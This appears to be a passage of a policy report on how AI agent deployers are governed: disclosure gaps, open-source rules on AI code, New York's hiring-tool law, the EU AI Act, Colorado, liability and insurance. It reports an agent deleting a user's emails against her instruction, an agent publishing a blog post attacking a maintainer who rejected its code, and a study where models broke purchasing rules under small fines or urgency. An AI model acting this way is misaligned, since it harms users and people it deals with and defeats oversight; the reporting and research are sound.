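A business that buys an AI agent needs to know what the agent can do, what its maker has tested and how to stop it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this information on 30 prominent products, including chat assistants, web browsers that act for the user, and platforms on which companies build their own agents. They searched public documents up to the end of 2025 and gave developers four weeks to correct the results, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

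The researchers looked for public information on eight safety fields for each product and found none for 135 of the 240 fields, or 56%. Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. An agent's risks depend on its tools and permissions as well as on the underlying model, so a model that gives safe answers in conversation could still delete the wrong files when it runs as an agent.

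The Index's findings cover all five practices:

| Practice | What the documents showed for 30 products |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information on outside testing |
| Telling people | 21 had no documented default of disclosing that they are AI |
| Limiting agents | 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that can act on their own had none |
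| Keeping logs | 10 gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions, while 12 offered no monitoring of use or only warnings about usage limits |
| Reporting incidents | 18 had a bug bounty or a way for outsiders to report security flaws |

Some companies may do more than they publish, and the products have changed since 2025. But a hospital choosing between two agents can't reward the better-tested one if neither developer publishes its tests, so v is low even for customers who care.

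The business platforms had the least safety information, with 66% of their safety fields empty. Many did have data security certificates, which buyers have long asked for. Customers may get the evidence they know to ask for, and few yet know to ask how an agent behaves when a web page contains hostile instructions.

These platforms also tend to leave safety measures to the deployer. For example, a company that uses one to build a customer-service agent is usually responsible for telling customers that they are dealing with an AI. HubSpot's agents need a person's approval to act by default, but the deployer can let them run without it when an event, such as a database change, triggers them. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't anticipate every use and the deployer can't inspect the model. Each may assume that the other has dealt with a risk.

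### OpenClaw: an agent anyone could deploy

OpenClaw gave individuals a powerful agent with few limits set in advance. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can read files, send email and run commands. Someone who ran it only to manage a private inbox was not a deployer under the EU's AI Act, and so had none of a deployer's duties. Any restraint by such users had to come from their own caution or from the community around the software.

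Some users kept it on a spare computer with accounts created for the purpose, so that a mistake could do little damage, while others gave it their main email account and all their files. By the end of January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 installations that could be reached from the public internet, although not all of them were necessarily open to intruders.

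Expertise didn't always help. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete but to take no action until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the software had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer. An instruction to ask first is a weak limit because an agent can lose it. If she had given the agent permission to read emails but not to delete them, it couldn't have deleted any, even after losing the instruction.

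OpenClaw's volunteers responded quickly. The project's documentation already warned that no setup was perfectly secure, and one maintainer told users that the software was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. These warnings expressed a norm, but thousands of newcomers had never met the people who held it. The volunteers then changed the software so that its control service required a password or similar credential to run, which affected every user who installed the new version.

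They also tightened the rules for add-ons, which anyone could publish in a shared directory. The security company Koi found that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it examined, about 12%, were malicious. The project began scanning add-ons automatically, required publishers to have an account at least a week old, and hid any add-on that several users reported. This made the project a gatekeeper for its users, much as browser makers were for websites. Its power was limited because people could keep running an old version or get add-ons elsewhere.

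### Rules for AI-written code

The same month, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the code because the project wanted a human contributor. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice. At first nobody knew who was running the agent, so there was no one to hold responsible.

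Many open-source projects were already writing rules for AI-assisted contributions. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) searched 800 of the most popular GitHub projects and found 37 with explicit rules. They found another 30 by following links from those projects. Half of the GitHub projects for which they give an adoption date adopted their policy in or after November 2025, only months before the researchers collected the rules in February 2026.

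The 67 projects took three main approaches:

| Approach | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept AI-assisted work on certain conditions | 40 | llama.cpp allows AI only as an assistant and requires contributors to disclose its use |
| Prohibit it, sometimes with narrow exceptions | 14 | NetBSD presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted" and requires prior approval |
| Apply the same quality rules to all work | 13 | curl holds contributors to the same licensing and quality standards with or without AI |

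The projects disagreed partly because they had different concerns. QEMU, which simulates computer hardware, banned AI-generated code because its copyright status was unsettled, a problem contributors can't resolve by checking the code carefully. More often, projects complained about the time needed for review. A contributor can generate a thousand lines in minutes, but a volunteer may need hours to review them. The FastAPI project described careless AI submissions as "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort".

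This is one of the clearest cases of a norm forming among people who work with AI, and the conditions for enforcing it are unusually good. The maintainers have to deal with bad submissions themselves, and they decide what enters the project. Rejecting a bad submission saves them work, so self-interest is enough reason to enforce the norm. By contrast, a patient harmed by a triage tool has no comparable power over the hospital.

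Some of the rules are much easier to enforce than others. A maintainer can see whether a contributor has included test results, kept the change small and answered questions about it. She often can't tell whether AI wrote the code, so honest contributors may follow a disclosure rule while others ignore it. Projects such as JabRef, a bibliography manager, also keep files in their repositories that instruct coding agents not to submit changes automatically, but these work only if the agent reads and follows them.

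The sample doesn't show how common such policies are. The 37 projects from the first search amount to about 5% of the 800 collections, although some of the 800 contained no software. Following links between policies also favours projects that cite one another, so the community may look more connected than it is. At least 23 of the 67 projects mixed approaches, so projects have agreed that they need rules before agreeing on what those rules should be.

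OWASP, the volunteer group behind the list of common web security flaws, has tried to give AI developers and deployers a similar starting point. In 2023 it published its first list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and in December 2025 it published a separate list for AI agents. The first list includes "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. What happened to Yue's inbox is a good example. Like the web list, the AI lists are not binding by themselves. The web list gained force when card networks made secure coding a requirement in merchants' contracts, and a large buyer of AI agents could do the same with the new lists.

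### Do AI agents follow norms?

As deployers hand decisions to AI agents, how those agents respond to rules starts to matter. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a purchasing assistant at an imaginary company. An employee asked which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, delivered more slowly and had worse reviews. The study varied the assistant's instructions about certificates and ran each version 25 times per model.

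| Message in the instructions, with no fine mentioned | Average share of certified choices |
|---|---|
| None | 0–8% |
| The state has a regulation covering such purchases | 69% |
| Competitors have started to require certified suppliers | 80% |
| Local community groups are criticising companies that don't use them | 94% |
| A state regulation requires certified suppliers | about 98% |

The first four rows are the researchers' own comparison. The regulation in the second row was worded vaguely, as something the legal department wanted staff to be aware of, so these rows are weak evidence that agents respect community opinion more than government. The last row is an average calculated from the results for individual models in a version that stated the legal requirement plainly. In that version, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the law did at least as well as any norm.

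The paper describes the community message as replacing the regulation in one place, and as coming before it in the instructions in another. If both were present, the 94% reflects the combined effect of a norm and a law, and is not evidence of whether the norm could replace the law. The "community" also consisted of local activists. The message about competitors was closer to a trade norm, and it had a smaller effect.

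Mentioning a fine could reduce compliance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time when Okamoto and colleagues gave it only the requirement, but 34% of the time when they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine was no larger than the saving from breaking the rule, and the company would probably not have to pay it. Similarly, in a well-known study of Israeli day-care centres, more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a small fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Five of the other models still complied every time, so the effect depends heavily on which model a deployer chooses.

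None of this shows that people follow norms more readily than laws. A hospital manager who ignores a law can be sued, and one who ignores a norm may have to explain herself at the next regional meeting. The models had no job or reputation to lose and no colleagues to face. They were trained on human writing, so they may imitate how people talk about rules without sharing people's reasons for obeying them.

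In the experiment, when the regulation was vaguely worded, the fine was small and the employee said the order was urgent, each of the twelve models chose a certified supplier in at most 9% of runs. An added instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, fully restored compliance in only one model. A deployer that needs an agent to follow a rule would do better to block the forbidden purchase in the ordering system or send urgent requests to a person.

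## Laws, liability and insurance aimed at deployers

Norms tend to miss the deployers who care least, and statutes can miss them too, although reaching them is the usual argument for a statute. A fair comparison therefore has to look at how laws work in practice. The best-studied law aimed at AI deployers is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023 against employers that use automated hiring tools.

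### What New York asks of employers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The law therefore requires versions of testing and telling people, two of the five practices.

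The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", American enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination. The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90.

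The law sets no minimum ratio, and according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance does not require employers to act on a bad result. The idea was that applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, which would lead employers to choose fairer ones. In the compliance condition, the city used a penalty to raise v, the chance that outsiders see what a deployer does, and relied on reputation for the rest.

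### The employer decides whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two recruitment agencies score applicants with the same program, using weights that applicants can't see. The law applies to the first agency, which gives the score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25%, but not to the second, which gives the interview 40% and the score 35%.

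In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job applicant could find employers' audit reports and notices. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one had stopped using its tools for New York jobs.

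The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites didn't necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may be ignoring the rules. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices emailed to applicants. The sample consisted mostly of employers that recruit graduates like them.

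Audits remained scarce. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) reported finding 116 by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law.

An employer may have good reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year; the other figures here are hypothetical. If an audit costs $20,000, a chance of punishment of just under 4% would make it worth buying. But publishing a poor ratio could also help someone sue for discrimination. If that adds a 5% chance of losing $2 million, the expected cost of complying rises to $120,000 and the break-even chance to about 22%. Giving the interview slightly more weight than the score would be cheaper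 still.

### What the published audits miss

Wright and colleagues counted 386 published impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published results are therefore probably better than is typical.

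Missing data can also make these tools look fairer than they are. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule once applicants of unknown sex or race were taken into account. If the tool in the earlier example also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true rate for women would be 40 of 120, and the ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8.

An honest audit of overall selection rates can also overlook bias within particular kinds of job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. A check like New York's would have found no significant difference. But the impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

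### Waiting for complaints

The city gave enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly waited for complaints and received few. An applicant who doesn't know that a program rejected her has no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. Auditors had called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

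The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had published an audit, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply and missing those that had posted nothing.

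The department's commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

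Enforcement of Local Law 144 may soon tighten. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. In August, however, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as a possibility.

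The law's record so far mainly shows what happens when a statute has a vague scope and an unprepared enforcer, not that no hiring law can work. But the law did little to reach the careless employers that norms miss, which matters to anyone who expects a statute to reach them.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act relies less on the deployer's own view of whether it applies. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring and emergency patient triage, though it exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks. Article 26 sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems, and they overlap with most of the five practices:

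| Practice | What Article 26 requires |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | No test of the system itself, but any input data the deployer controls must be relevant and representative enough for the purpose |
| Telling people | Employers must tell workers before using a system on them, and deployers must tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them |
| Limiting what a system may do | Deployers must follow the developer's instructions and assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system |
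| Keeping logs | Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them |
| Reporting incidents | Deployers must tell the developer and the authorities about serious incidents, and suspend a system that seems to pose a serious risk |

Deployers that breach Article 26 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a hospital could comply with the article without testing its triage tool on its own past cases. Most American hospitals with predictive models say they have tested them on local data, so on this point their common practice already goes further than the Act requires.

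Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay parts of the Act, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists as one of several signs of worry about overregulation. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. A firm that was adding logs only because it expected the law can now put them off for another year.

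### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it once and repealed it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter-touch regime. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and compulsory impact assessments (Goodwin). It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

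The remaining duties are mostly to inform people and let them object. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises them. A deployer that uses automated technology in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, say what part the technology played, and tell them how to request human review. They can also correct wrong data about themselves.

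The law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which includes ranking, scoring or recommending people. Regulators are still deciding how much influence is enough. If they set a low threshold, an agency could not avoid the law by giving the interview slightly more weight than the score, as it can in New York.

Enforcement looks gentle at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people harmed by a violation can't sue under it. Until 2030, deployers also get 60 days to fix a problem unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind the office later. Rejected tenants have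 reason to worry that the office will keep it, since most careless landlords' violations are neither egregious nor intentional.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside them because the underlying privacy law covers only some businesses. In Illinois, since January 2026, an employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect or if it fails to tell employees about the AI. Cunningham and Witt report that the state has postponed its detailed rules on these notices.

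Congress has not passed a general law on AI deployers. The bills pending in December 2026 mainly address the companies that build the most powerful models, so they would do little about an untested triage tool or a recruitment agency's scoring program.

### How a trade's custom becomes a legal duty

A deployer can face legal consequences without any of these statutes, because courts often judge negligence by what others in the trade do.

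American courts treat industry custom as evidence of due care, but they decide for themselves whether it was enough. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard them took shelter, but these two had no working receivers. The owners could argue that few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held them liable. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices.

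Under the test as Hand expressed it in a 1947 case, a precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. In the invented example from the start of this report, testing the triage tool costs the hospital 10,000 a year and spares patients 30,000 in harm. By Hand's standard, the hospital should test the tool even if no other hospital does. Negligence law counts the harm to patients, which the hospital left out of its own calculation.

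Suppose the tool ranks a woman with a heart attack as a minor case, and she suffers lasting damage during a four-hour wait. Her lawyer might argue as follows:

1. A professional association had published a checklist that told hospitals to test such tools on their own records.
2. Most hospitals in the region followed it, as their staff can testify.
3. This hospital's website announced the same policy, but the hospital has no test results.
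4. A test would have shown that the tool underrated women with her symptoms, and the hospital would then have fixed or replaced it.

The checklist could be used as evidence against the hospital even if it was voluntary. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider a hospital's own bylaws and a private accreditation body's standards as evidence of what care required. The patient, a young man, had lost a leg after staff neglected the poor circulation below his plaster cast. The bylaws and standards did not settle the case, but they helped him win.

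The hospital's better defence is to dispute the last step. It could argue that its test would have used too few cases to reveal the problem, or that the nurse would have made the same mistake without the tool. It could also argue that doctors used the tool as most of their colleagues do. American courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors than to tug owners, and in many states the profession's custom largely defines the standard of care.

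Liability also makes empty promises riskier. If the hospital published a testing policy for 500 and ran no tests, the patient's lawyer can use the policy as evidence against it. Some hospitals will respond by testing, and others by publishing vaguer policies. Connecticut has tried to reward testing. Its new law on automated hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they hear discrimination claims, according to Cunningham and Witt.

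### An airline and its chatbot

Deployers have also tried to blame their AI systems. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page on the site, according to which the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the money, but Air Canada refused.

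In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

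The tribunal decided the case as a small claim, and its decision does not bind other courts. But its reasoning relied on ordinary law and would probably apply to a bank or a shop. Moffatt had an unusually easy case because he had a screenshot of the answer, knew exactly what it had cost him, and needed no expert to explain how the chatbot worked.

### Insurers and buyers

Many deployers have liability insurance, so an insurer may pay for their mistakes. A hospital has less reason to test if its insurer charges every hospital the same premium. An insurer that charges less to hospitals that can show test results becomes a gatekeeper. For the hypothetical hospital, the test costs 4,000 more than it is worth, and a premium discount of that size would make up the difference.

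Cyber insurance shows how this can work. After heavy losses to ransomware, insurers began asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, accusing it of misstating its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. An insurer has money at stake and can check a client's answers after a loss, so adopting a safeguard in name only is riskier under an insurance policy than under a pledge.

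Some insurers have started by excluding AI risks. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion that would remove any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to offer exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. These filings do not show how many deployers have lost cover.

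Some insurers sell cover for AI with conditions attached. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. Armilla first assesses how well the model works, so the deployer gets a test as part of the purchase. The policy pays if performance later falls too far below the assessed level. Demand may be growing. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% said they wanted cover for generative AI. But respondents didn't have to commit to buying it, and the survey didn't count policies sold.

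Large buyers can impose terms too, as card networks did for secure coding. The biggest is the US government. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI, unless they granted themselves a waiver. A companion memo set terms for new AI contracts, including limits on vendors' use of government data. The European Commission hosts model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, for public bodies that buy AI, but they are voluntary.

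Smaller buyers have less say over contract terms. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% committed to full regulatory compliance. If a clinic accepts a liability cap and its insurance excludes AI, it may have to bear most of a loss itself. A clinic that knows about both terms has a strong reason to be careful.

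### Harm that never becomes a claim

Lawsuits make deployers pay only for harm that somebody can prove, and insurance premiums depend on those lawsuits. Testing is worthwhile for the hypothetical hospital only if patients recover at least 4,000 of the 30,000 in yearly harm, or about 13%. If only one in twenty harmed patients (5%) wins full compensation, the hospital expects to pay 1,500, so it skips the test.

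Many people harmed by AI systems never learn what happened. The first American settlement over automated hiring bias, in 2023, involved the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The bias was discovered because an applicant sent in two applications that were identical except for the birth date, and only the younger version got an interview. Few people run that test, and it works only when the rule is so crude. If a program slightly lowered older applicants' scores, no single applicant could show that she would otherwise have got the job.

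Group lawsuits can help when many people suffer the same small harm. Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs, sued the software company Workday over its screening tools. In 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age-discrimination claim. Plaintiffs in a large group can use statistics to show a pattern that one applicant's experience can't establish. They need records to do this, so a deployer that keeps no logs is harder to sue.

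New EU rules on defective products, which now cover software, make proof easier in some cases. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its link to the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The rules mainly target manufacturers. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would also have made some claims against deployers easier.

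Some losses can't be recovered in court. A patient who waits four hours in fear and then recovers usually has little to claim, and if a nurse catches an error before it does harm, no one has a claim. Even a strong claim is worthless against a deployer that can't pay, such as a two-person recruitment agency with few assets and no insurance. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for this reason, but neither Local Law 144 nor Article 26 requires it of AI deployers.
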